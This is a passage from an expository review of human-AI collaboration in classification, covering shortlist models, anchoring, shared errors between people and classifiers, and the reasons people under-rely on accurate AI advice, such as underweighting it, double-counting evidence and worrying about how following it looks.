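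The gain of 2.7 points is the largest possible from combining these two independent rankings. If every true order is equally likely beforehand, checking all 36 pairs of rankings shows that no rule scores above 59.9%.

### Why equal partners gain

The gain doesn't depend on the numbers used here. Donahue and colleagues prove that when there are three or more possible labels, a person choosing from the AI's top two is always more accurate than either the person or the AI alone, provided their Mallows rankings are independent and equally accurate. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, later extended this to every list longer than one label and shorter than the full set.

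The proof for a shortlist of two labels matches each recovery with one loss. Suppose the algorithm ranks the labels cheetah, leopard, jaguar, and the person ranks them in the correct order, which is leopard, jaguar, cheetah. The person picks "leopard" from the shortlist of "cheetah" and "leopard", which is a recovery. Now swap "leopard" and "cheetah" in both rankings. The algorithm ranks "leopard" first, but the person ranks it last and picks "cheetah", which is a loss.

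The swap removes one reversed pair from the algorithm's ranking, which makes that ranking twice as likely. It adds three reversed pairs to the person's ranking, which makes that ranking one-eighth as likely. The recovery is therefore four times as likely as its matching loss. When the list has two labels, the swap always removes exactly one reversed pair from the algorithm's ranking and adds at least one to the person's, so no loss is more likely than its matching recovery, and some are less likely.

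### When one party is more accurate

When the person and the algorithm are equally accurate alone, the pair is certain to be more accurate than either, but a moderate difference between them can remove this gain. If the person alone is right 57.1% of the time in the three-label example, the pair beats both only when the algorithm alone is right between about 50.6% and 61.4% of the time. Below that range, the algorithm leaves "leopard" off the list too often for the pair to beat the person alone. Above it, the pair does worse than the algorithm alone because the person replaces correct first choices more often than they fix wrong ones.

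Donahue and colleagues show that the range is lopsided whenever there are three labels and the algorithm shows two. However accurate the person is, a slightly less accurate algorithm can still help them. The range in which a person can help a more accurate algorithm is much narrower.

It also matters who makes the final choice. Suppose one party is right 69.2% of the time and the other 57.1%. Joint accuracy is 67.6% if the better one picks from the other's list and 63.7% if the better one writes the list, both lower than the better one would achieve alone. (The formula in the paper's Lemma 4 swaps these roles, but the text beside it has them right.) Making the list-writer more accurate helps less and less, because a good algorithm already lists the right label nearly every time. A more accurate person picks the right label from those lists more often.

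Donahue and colleagues also ran simulations with a second kind of noise, in which the person and the algorithm each estimate every label's value with a random error and rank the labels by those estimates. With ten labels and two shown, equally accurate partners again gained from working together, and a more accurate person again had more to gain than a more accurate algorithm.

### Anchoring: noise without new information

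All of this assumes that seeing the AI's order leaves the person's own ranking unchanged. To model anchoring, Donahue and colleagues replace the count of reversed pairs in the person's ranking with a weighted average:

(1 − w) × (pairs reversed relative to the true order) + w × (pairs reversed relative to the algorithm's order)

The person's ranking is independent of the algorithm's when w = 0, and when w = 1 the person treats the algorithm's order as the truth and produces a noisy copy of it.

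In the three-label example, a fully anchored person ranks the AI's first label above its second with probability 2/3, regardless of which is right. The first label is right 57.1% of the time and the second 28.6%. Joint accuracy is therefore 57.1% × 2/3 + 28.6% × 1/3 = 47.6%, which is 9.5 percentage points below the accuracy of the AI's first label.

The person here adds noise but no new information, because nothing they see in the photograph guides their choice. The first label is right 57.1% of the time and the second half as often, so switching to the second lowers accuracy on average. If they could choose from all three labels, they would sometimes pick the third, and accuracy would fall to 42.9%.

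Donahue and colleagues prove that under full anchoring, the person and the algorithm together always do worse than the algorithm alone, however accurate each is, as long as the list has more than one label. Even a very accurate person does not prevent this, because their accuracy only makes them better at copying the algorithm's order.

Partial anchoring is more realistic, and in the example it does not take much to remove the gain:

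| Weight on the algorithm's order (w) | Departure rate | Recovery rate | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.2% | 46.6% | 59.9% |
| 0.25 | 30.9% | 40.8% | 57.0% |
| 0.50 | 31.7% | 34.6% | 53.8% |
| 0.75 | 32.6% | 28.2% | 50.6% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 22.2% | 47.6% |

The gain disappears at a weight of about 0.24. In simulations with five labels, Donahue and colleagues found a gain only when anchoring was weak, the list was short, or both. They note that the best list for an anchored person may contain only one label.

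The departure column shows that anchored people in this model reject slightly more correct first suggestions. This is strange, because anchoring usually means sticking too closely to the first suggestion, so they should reject fewer. The weight w changes which order the person believes in, but not how prone they are to random slips.

The loss depends on that choice. In the switching model that Tejeda Lemus and colleagues fitted to the noisy photographs, a person who copies the AI at random ends up with an accuracy between their unaided accuracy and the AI's. If both are 57.1%, the result is also 57.1%. For the pair to do worse than the AI, the person must not only be influenced by it but also keep second-guessing a ranking they cannot improve.

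Some people probably do this. Those who classified plant photographs in Subramanian and colleagues' follow-up seem to have done so, since they had little to go on except the AI's ranking and still scored below its first suggestion. But nobody has estimated w from labelling data, and a candidate's position had no significant effect on how often fingerprint examiners missed a match.

### Errors that people and classifiers share

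Independence means that the person is just as likely to recognise the photographs the algorithm gets wrong as the ones it gets right. Campagner and colleagues, who use a similar assumption, call it an idealised case in which neither party sees the other's output. Hiding the output does not guarantee independence, though, because some photographs are hard for both people and algorithms.

In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, five kinds of neural network all misclassified the same 823 skin images, when about three at most would be expected if every image were equally hard. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, diagnosed 190 of the images that all the networks missed and 80 that all of them got right. The dermatologists were correct on 29.6% of the images the networks missed and 66.2% of those the networks got right. These groups are the two extremes, so the link between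 the networks' errors and the dermatologists' errors must be weaker across all images.

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) estimated the correlation directly for everyday objects. It compared 28,997 answers from 145 people on noisy photographs in 16 categories with five classifiers from 2012 to 2016, including AlexNet and VGG-19. On the less noisy photographs, the correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers.

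Newer work also finds that people's and classifiers' errors partly overlap. *Error consistency* measures how often two parties succeed and fail on the same images, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and classifiers on its test set of distorted images. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) re-analyses 52 networks and confirms that people's errors resemble other people's errors more than they resemble the networks'.

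A shortlist helps less when the person and the AI find the same photographs difficult, but it does not necessarily reduce accuracy. Suppose each gets 90% of the photographs right in an easy half and guesses among three labels in a hard half. Each alone then scores 61.7%, and together they score 62.0% with a list of two. The gain falls from 2.7 points to 0.3 because the shortlist adds nothing on the hard photographs and very little on the easy ones. The gain stays positive because the person and the AI are still equally accurate, and their errors are still independent, at each level of difficulty.

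Donahue and colleagues give shared information and anchoring as reasons independence may fail, but they analyse only the anchoring formula. This makes shared errors look more harmful than they have to be.

Steyvers and colleagues also worked out when a person and a classifier, combined by a formula, would be more accurate than both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers. The person and the classifier had to be very close in accuracy. The permitted gap would be wider if their errors were uncorrelated, but still limited. The classifiers in the study are old, and a current model would often be too accurate to fall within this range on undistorted photographs.

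Results are similar in other settings. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that, on real forecasting questions, current models' errors did not naturally meet the conditions for a gain, and prompting the models to make different errors helped little. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models people who count shared evidence twice. In that model, the range in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone also narrows as their information overlaps more.

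### Answers outside the list

Forbidding answers outside the list affects the result even more than independence. In the three-label example, the list omits "leopard" on 14.3% of photographs. On 8.2% of all photographs, the person would have correctly chosen "leopard" alone but cannot because it isn't listed. This is the counterfactual harm that Straitouri and colleagues measured. On another 10.9%, the person would have chosen a wrong label alone, but the list excludes it and they pick "leopard" instead.

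If people in the model could choose any label, they would choose the one at the top of their own ranking and score 57.1%, with or without the shortlist. The shortlist therefore helps in this model only by removing wrong labels.

The model leaves out other ways that real lists help. People recognise a word they had not thought of or treat the AI's order as evidence about the picture, and they can usually answer from outside the list. The model therefore describes the strict lists of Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez much better than it does ordinary ranked lists. The strong form of monotonicity is also built into the model, because each person's ranking stays the same whatever the list.

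### A person and an algorithm with different preferences

People also choose from shortlists of films or driving routes, where the best answer depends on who is choosing. Song and colleagues extended the model to such cases by giving each person their own true order, which may differ from the algorithm's. They ask whether a person does better with the algorithm than alone, but they don't compare the person and algorithm together with the algorithm alone, because there is no single right answer.

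Their opening example is a driver who prefers route 1 but has a 10% chance of mistaking route 2 for the better one. A map application that shows only routes 1 and 3 prevents this mistake, even though it wrongly ranks route 3 above route 2.

Labelling is closest to the case where only the top item has value. For this case, Song and colleagues prove that, at a given level of noise, the best algorithm for a person ranks the same item first as the person does and puts all the others in the reverse of the person's order. In the leopard example, this algorithm would tend to list "cheetah" as the alternative instead of "jaguar". The algorithm alone would still be right 57.1% of the time, but joint accuracy would rise from 59.9% to 62.6%, because people reject "cheetah" more easily. De Toni and colleagues' lists rely on the same effect by leaving out labels that a particular person confuses with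 the right one.

This is a good argument against training a classifier to share people's confusions if people will be choosing from its lists. But disagreement about the top item always makes the person worse off. When items in the middle also have some value, disagreement about them can help someone who is fairly accurate and hurt someone who makes many mistakes.

One algorithm often serves many people, whose preferences can conflict. If 99% of users want one thing and 1% want the opposite, the list that is best on average can leave the minority worse off than if they chose without the algorithm. Song and colleagues show that the best average result always comes from an algorithm without randomness, but that a little randomness can sometimes let every group benefit.

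They illustrated the conflict with about 5,000 people's sushi rankings, using simulated mistakes and menus that offered three of five kinds. As the simulated diners became better at knowing what they liked, a fixed menu eventually helped a smaller share of them.

Song and colleagues assume that people ignore the order of the items, which they admit is "almost certainly not true in practice". The gains they find from disagreement therefore apply to an unanchored person. A fully anchored person would choose the second label a third of the time whether it was "jaguar" or "cheetah", so they would do no better with "cheetah" on the list.

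### Combining rankings by vote

An organisation could ask several people and count votes instead of letting one party choose from the other's list. *When AI Influence Helps or Hurts* (Karge, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) models a panel whose members each rank the options and then see the AI's ranking. Each member copies the AI's top choice with a fixed probability and otherwise keeps their own. The option with the most votes wins.

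Copying the AI can help if the AI is good, but it also makes the members' errors depend on each other, because everyone who copies a wrong answer votes for the same wrong option. Karge and colleagues calculate a minimum probability that the right option wins. Their result requires copying to be rare enough that the panel still favors the right option on average, even when the AI picks a wrong one.

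In one example, a panel of 50 people chooses among three options, and each member is on average 30 percentage points more likely to favour the right option than either wrong one. Without the AI, the panel is guaranteed to succeed at least 78.9% of the time. If the AI is right 80% of the time and each member has a 5% chance of copying it, the guaranteed minimum rises to 82.7%. The formula applies to copying probabilities up to about 23%.

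*First Steps Towards Human-AI Ranking Aggregation*, an earlier paper by the same team, gives a harmful case. When the AI is right only 20% of the time and the copying probability is 10%, the guarantee falls to 15.9%. Much of that fall comes from a cruder formula, under which copying even a perfect AI lowers the guarantee, as the team points out. If the AI's errors are split evenly between the two wrong options, the newer formula gives 46.9% for the same case, still far below 78.9%.

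These figures are minimums, and the real success rate can be much higher. If each member of the 50-person panel is right 53% of the time and the errors are evenly split, the panel chooses the right option about 99% of the time, with or without the helpful AI. The rise from 78.9% to 82.7% is therefore a rise in the provable minimum, while accuracy itself barely changes.

The calculation also assumes that the members' first choices are independent. If people's choices were as correlated as they were on the noisy photographs, 50 votes would contain much less information than 50 independent ones. The vote also counts only top choices, although the panel and the AI both produce full rankings. A correct label in second place on the AI's list has no effect on the result, so the model leaves out the main reason for showing people more than one suggestion.

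## Why people depart from the AI's first suggestion when it is right

In image classification and other tasks, people with AI help often do better than they would alone but worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The table gives its average effects in standard deviations, so that tasks scored in different ways can be compared.

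| People with AI help, compared with | Average effect |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the person alone and the AI alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people alone were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI alone was better | −0.54 |

The results varied widely between experiments. On average, showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. In most of the tasks that involved choosing between options, the AI made a complete decision and the person then made the final one. The evidence therefore appears to come mostly from single suggestions and may not fully apply to ranked lists.

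When the AI is more accurate than people, those who switch to its answers at random will score somewhere between their own accuracy and the AI's, so random switching is enough to explain why they do worse than the AI alone. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. They would have scored about the same by taking the AI's answer in a random 78% of disagreements. In a bird photograph task with the same interface and an equally accurate AI, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Random switching can't explain that result, because 90% is higher than both the people's accuracy and the AI's. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

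*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person takes the AI's answer when it differs from their own. Researchers have proposed several reasons why people who are less accurate than the AI might rely on it too little or in the wrong cases, and more than one reason could apply to the same person.

### Giving the AI too little weight

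In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of how likely each condition was. Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the diagnoses that counted as correct. The AI did better than 78% of the radiologists on a standard measure of how well estimates separate patients with a condition from those without it.

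When the radiologists could see the AI's estimates, the average gap between their own estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their average accuracy did not improve.

To find out how much weight they gave the AI, the researchers compared readings of the same X-ray by the same radiologist with and without help. The model that fitted best was roughly this:

final odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (AI's likelihood ratio)^0.26

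Odds of 0.25 correspond to a probability of 20%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the AI's estimate if the patient has the condition, divided by its probability if they do not. If the radiologist and the AI had independent information, both exponents should be 1.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance that a patient has a condition, and the AI's estimate is nine times more probable if the patient has it than if the patient doesn't. The correct odds are 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, or a probability of 69%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the odds are only 0.52, or 34%. The radiologist moves towards the AI's estimate but still answers "absent".

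Low effort is an unlikely cause. Some of the radiologists could earn a bonus for accuracy, but the bonus did not significantly change the effect of the AI. Open distrust does not explain much either, since Agarwal and colleagues report that only 16% of participants in a closing survey thought the AI was inaccurate.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* found a similar weight in a very different group, online workers. They answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models from 2024. The workers gave the AI's evidence 0.285 of the weight it deserved. With GPT-4o, the stronger model, they scored 85.1%, while GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%.

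The researchers then simulated a rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and how often the AI got that question right. The real workers had chosen GPT-4o's answer in 70% of disagreements, while the rule chose it in 92% and scored 87.7%, recovering most of the shortfall. With the weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, the rule scored 1.4 points lower than the real workers, presumably because they could read the AI's reasoning, which the rule didn't use.

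These weights are harder to interpret than the radiologists'. The researchers measured the strength of the AI's evidence by having it answer each question up to 50 times and counting how often it was right. The workers saw only its response, so some of their apparent undertrust may come from not knowing which responses were reliable.

Underweighting the AI also cannot explain everything the radiologists did. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a person whose only mistake is giving the AI too little weight never makes a worse decision because of its help. Such a person adjusts in the right direction but not far enough, so the evidence justifies any change they make to their answer. Yet the radiologists became less accurate with the AI's help when the AI was uncertain, and also when they had been confident that a condition was absent. Underweighting can explain why people remain less accurate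 than a better AI, but some other mistake must have made its help harmful.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so the radiologist has already taken some of the AI's evidence into account. Agarwal and colleagues compared three versions of their model, and the one in which radiologists treat the AI as an independent source fitted the radiologists' readings far better than the two that allow for this overlap. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison.

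Ignoring the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own can even make someone revise their estimate in the wrong direction. For example, a radiologist sees clear signs of a condition that one patient in five has, and puts the probability at 80%. The AI usually gives about 70% on X-rays like this one, but this time it gives 40%. A radiologist who treats that estimate as independent evidence becomes surer that the patient has the condition, because 40% is twice the normal rate. They should become less sure, because 40% is unusually low for an image with such clear signs.

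The radiologists made this kind of mistake. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their own estimates on average, although using it correctly would have lowered them. When ignoring the overlap would move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction, AI help increased the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it would move the estimate in the right direction but not far enough, AI help reduced the average error by 0.095. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone.

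*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, published in November 2026, works out when double-counting does harm. Its model treats the evidence about a yes-or-no question as a set of cues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. A person who ignores the overlap adds up the two bodies of evidence:

total evidence = own evidence + β × AI's evidence

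Here β is the person's trust in the AI, and β = 1 means they apply no discount. Help from a weak AI makes this person less accurate than they would be alone if

λ > 1 − β/2

When a person fully trusts a weak AI and its evidence overlaps with theirs by more than half, improving the AI at first lowers the person's accuracy, because they count more evidence twice and gain little that is new. Accuracy rises again once the AI has enough new evidence to make up for the double-counting.

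The formulas imply that this effect is small. If a person is right 76% of the time alone and fully trusts an AI with an overlap of 90%, their accuracy with its help falls from 76.0% to 75.1% as the AI's own accuracy rises from 50% to 65%. It returns to 76% when the AI reaches 74%. So even with extreme overlap, the loss is less than one percentage point, and it occurs while the AI is less accurate than the person.

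Double-counting has a different effect when the AI is more accurate than the person. The person still adds their own evidence at full strength, even though the AI has already used much of it, and when the AI is accurate enough, this adds more error than information. With an overlap of 50% and full trust, the same person does worse than the AI alone once its accuracy passes about 82%. With half as much trust (β = 0.5), this happens at about 80%. Low trust therefore protects people from a weak AI whose evidence overlaps with theirs, but makes them less accurate when the AI is strong. Telling the radiologists to trust the AI more would correct their low trust but could make their double-counting worse.

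The paper's own data do not support the extreme form of the theory. When the researchers constrained their model so that workers ignored the overlap completely, its error grew 141-fold. The overlap was also small, at an estimated 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. It was highest in mathematics (about 20%) and almost absent in moral reasoning. These were text questions, and overlap may well be higher when a person and a classifier both rely only on the same picture. But among the studies here, only the radiologists' readings show people double-counting what they see in an image.

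### Not knowing when the advice is right

People may reject good advice because they don't recognise it as good. Berger and colleagues test this with signal detection theory, which they use to measure separately how well people can tell right advice from wrong and how readily they switch to the AI's answer.

The theory needs two rates. The hit rate, H, is how often people adopt the AI's answer when it is right and theirs is wrong. The false alarm rate, F, is how often they adopt it when it is wrong and theirs is right. Let z convert a rate into the matching point on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then:

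- discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- response bias: c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

A d′ of 0 means people cannot tell right advice from wrong. A positive c means they are reluctant to switch, whatever the quality of the advice.

Across the ten datasets, H was 34% and F was 20%, which gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. With that d′, a person who saw one right and one wrong piece of advice side by side would pick the right one about 62% of the time.

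We can combine these rates with how often people and the AI disagreed to see which of the two problems causes more errors. All ten tasks had two possible answers, so exactly one side was right in each disagreement. The AI was right and the person wrong in 21% of all cases, and the reverse was true in 13%.

| How the disagreement is settled | Takes the AI's answer when it is right | Takes the AI's answer when it is wrong | Gain over the person's own answers |
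|---|---|---|---|
| The person decides, as observed | 34% | 20% | 4.5 points |
| The person always follows the AI | 100% | 100% | 8.0 points |
| The person decides, with the same d′ and the best possible c | 91% | 82% | 8.5 points |
| A second person decides, as observed | 71% | 53% | 8.0 points |
| The person can tell perfectly | 100% | 0% | 21.0 points |

The gains are approximate because they come from rounded averages over very different tasks, but they suggest that most of the shortfall below the AI comes from reluctance to switch. People could have closed that gap by switching far more often, without getting any better at judging the advice. If they had stayed equally reluctant, they would have needed a d′ of about 1.04 to match the AI, more than twice what they had. The gains also suggest why people rarely do much better than the AI: with discrimination this poor, even the best policy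 beats it by only half a point.

The row for the second person suggests the same thing. It covers the method Berger and colleagues call a hybrid confirmation tree, in which a second person who has not seen the AI's answer settles disagreements. The rates in the table give these tie-breakers a d′ of about 0.48, hardly better than that of people deciding about their own answers. When the AI was right, the tie-breakers sided with it twice as often as those people did, mainly because they sided with it more often in general, having no earlier answer of their own to defend.

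Berger and colleagues name both causes but emphasize discrimination more in their abstract. If the aim is to stop people falling below the AI, reluctance looks more important, at least on these averages. The balance differs between tasks. In one dataset on deceptive hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, and taking more advice would have been enough to match the tie-breaker method. In a dataset on book reviews, where people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, people were neither too reluctant nor too willing to take advice, and only much better discrimination would have helped.

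The researchers simulated the tie-breaks in these datasets by pairing people who had judged the same cases without AI. The method also depends on having only two possible answers. With a thousand labels, the second person could easily name a third one and leave the tie unbroken.

Attempts to help people discriminate between good and bad advice have had little success. Four of the datasets included a total of 16 conditions in which the AI explained its answers, and Berger and colleagues found no clear overall rise in d′. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) varied how closely an AI's judgements resembled people's. People accepted more of the good advice from the human-like version, but also more of the bad, so making the AI more or less human-like did not seem to help them tell the two apart.

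### Choosing in proportion to the odds

Even someone who knows the exact odds may choose badly. In a well-known psychology experiment, people repeatedly guess which of two lights will come on. If one light comes on 70% of the time, the best policy is to guess that light every time. Many people instead guess it about 70% of the time, a pattern called probability matching, and are right only about 58% of the time.

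A ranked list with probabilities invites the same mistake. Suppose the AI gives five labels chances of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, and these are accurate. Someone who always takes the first is right 60% of the time. Someone who picks each label as often as it is likely to be correct is right this often:

0.60² + 0.20² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.415

Matchers lose 18.5 percentage points of accuracy because they reject 40% of the correct first suggestions and correct only about 14% of the wrong ones. The loss is smaller when the AI is more confident. With the probabilities that ResNet-18 gave for the dog photograph, a matcher would be right about 79% of the time, compared with 88.5% for someone who always took the first suggestion.

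Unlike an anchored person, a matcher can believe exactly the right probabilities and still lose accuracy by acting on them in the wrong way.

Rejecting advice at random can lower accuracy even further if considering the advice takes time. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) gives the example of an aid that is right 70% of the time and a person who is right 60% of the time alone. The person accepts the aid's advice half the time. When they reject it, they have less time left to solve the problem and are right only 40% of the time. Their overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 55%, which is below the 60% they would have scored without the aid.

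An experiment from 1986 comes close to showing this behaviour with a decision aid. *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) reports that Arkes and colleagues asked people to judge from three grades whether a student had made the honours list. They gave participants a simple rule that was right 70% of the time, and warned some of them that most people who tried to beat it did much worse. Most participants departed from the rule anyway and scored lower than they would have by following it. Matching would produce this result, but so would overconfidence or the wish to take on a challenge.

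Subramanian, Zhang and Desmond, each writing with colleagues, reported no test of probability matching in their ranked-label experiments. To test for it, researchers would have to show the same picture with different probabilities beside it and check whether each person's choices followed those probabilities. Finding that people choose labels with a stated chance of 60% about 60% of the time would not be enough, because people also tend to disagree about pictures that the AI classifies with low confidence.

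Some evidence also suggests that matching is not a main cause. People's departures from the AI's first suggestion usually depend on the picture, which they would not if people were matching. In the knee MRI study, for example, radiologists who rejected a correct AI diagnosis had nearly always misread the scan beforehand. Matching is more plausible when people have almost nothing to go on except the list, as was the case for many people who identified plants from AlexNet's labels.

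### Being seen to follow the AI

People may also reject advice they believe is right because they worry about how accepting it would look. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this by hiring 450 US freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork. Each labelled 50 of the noisy photographs from the research by Steyvers and colleagues, which also supplied the AI. Workers answered first, then saw the AI's recommendation and could switch to it. Almog told them the AI was right 85% of the time.

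A human resources specialist scored the workers afterwards, and 30% of them would get a second job at twice the pay. The specialist saw every worker's final accuracy and, for two thirds of them, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see. They also knew the specialist had been told to judge who would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI, so using the AI well should have counted in their favour.

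| | AI use private | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Switched to the AI, all pictures | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched to the AI when it disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who reached the AI's 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Making workers' AI use visible significantly reduced both switching and final accuracy. Workers in the visible group spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but the small difference in the accuracy of those answers was not significant. They also did not become choosier about advice. When Almog simulated the private group randomly giving up 14% of its switches, its average gain from the AI fell from 23.8 points to 20.4, almost exactly the visible group's gain of 20.3 points.

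The workers seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves. Almog let them choose whether their public feedback would mention their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. In the visible group, whose feedback was also supposed to show whether they had used the AI more than average, 26% chose confidence, compared with 12% of the private group.

The workers' fear was reasonable, judging by how they scored each other. Almog later asked some of them to score other workers' records, and paid each scorer according to the accuracy of the worker they were matched with. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a score by about one point, and each extra percentage point of switching to the AI lowered it by 0.36. Three more switches therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their good record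 did not reduce the effect of visibility.

But reputation explains only part of the shortfall. Workers whose AI use was private still finished about six points below the AI, and making it visible widened the gap by less than three more. Even the private group kept its own answer in 36% of disagreements, although the AI was far more accurate. The group did choose when to switch better than chance, scoring roughly five points above the 74% or so expected from switching at random in 64% of disagreements. Copying the AI every time would have added another six points.

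The effect may also depend on the procedure. Asking people to answer before they see the AI's suggestions records every change of mind. If the ranked list appears beside the picture from the start, an evaluator can see that a person agreed with the AI, but not whether they needed its help.

### Whether feedback and practice close the gap

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists became faster as they got used to the software, but found no sign that the quality of their diagnoses changed with the order in which they worked. Before starting, the radiologists saw 50 example X-rays with the AI's output for each. One group then made 240 readings each, over four sessions at least two weeks apart. Agarwal and colleagues also cite research showing that experience and unaided skill did not reliably predict how much a radiologist's accuracy improved with the AI, but that radiologists who had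 a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more.

It may help to show people how they compare with the AI, as Liang and colleagues did. In their main task, people judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right, with an aid that they knew was right 70% of the time. Without the aid, people were typically right about 95% of the time on easy displays and about 52% on hard ones. They learned to ignore the aid on the easy displays and use it on the hard ones. On an even mix, someone who did this perfectly would be right 82.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% alone and 70% by always following the aid. More chances to learn about the aid led people to use it more, to experiment with it and to check its recommendations.

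Feedback had the opposite effect in the 1986 experiment, where people departed from the 70% rule more often when they learned the right answer each time. This may be because the two tasks gave people different things to learn. With the dots, people could see which displays were easy, and the aid's weakness on those was obvious. In the task with grades, people would have done best by following the rule every time, but it still failed on three students in ten, and they may have taken each failure as a reason to try something else.

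If an image classifier's first suggestion is right 95% of the time, someone who gets feedback on 400 pictures sees only about 20 of its errors. That gives them little to learn from, especially if the errors have little in common. Any rule they invent to catch the errors will usually make them reject some correct suggestions too.

Immediate feedback may still be enough to make people as accurate as the AI. In the noisy-image study, crowd workers matched a classifier that was more accurate than they were on their own, and the researchers judged their reliance on it nearly optimal. Feedback may have helped them, but so may seeing the classifier's confidence in every category. Almog's workers saw pictures from the same source but received only a single recommendation, and the gap in skill between them and the AI was much wider. They stayed about six points below the AI. None of these experiments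 gave people months of feedback on the same AI, so they don't show whether people would eventually match its accuracy or level off below it.
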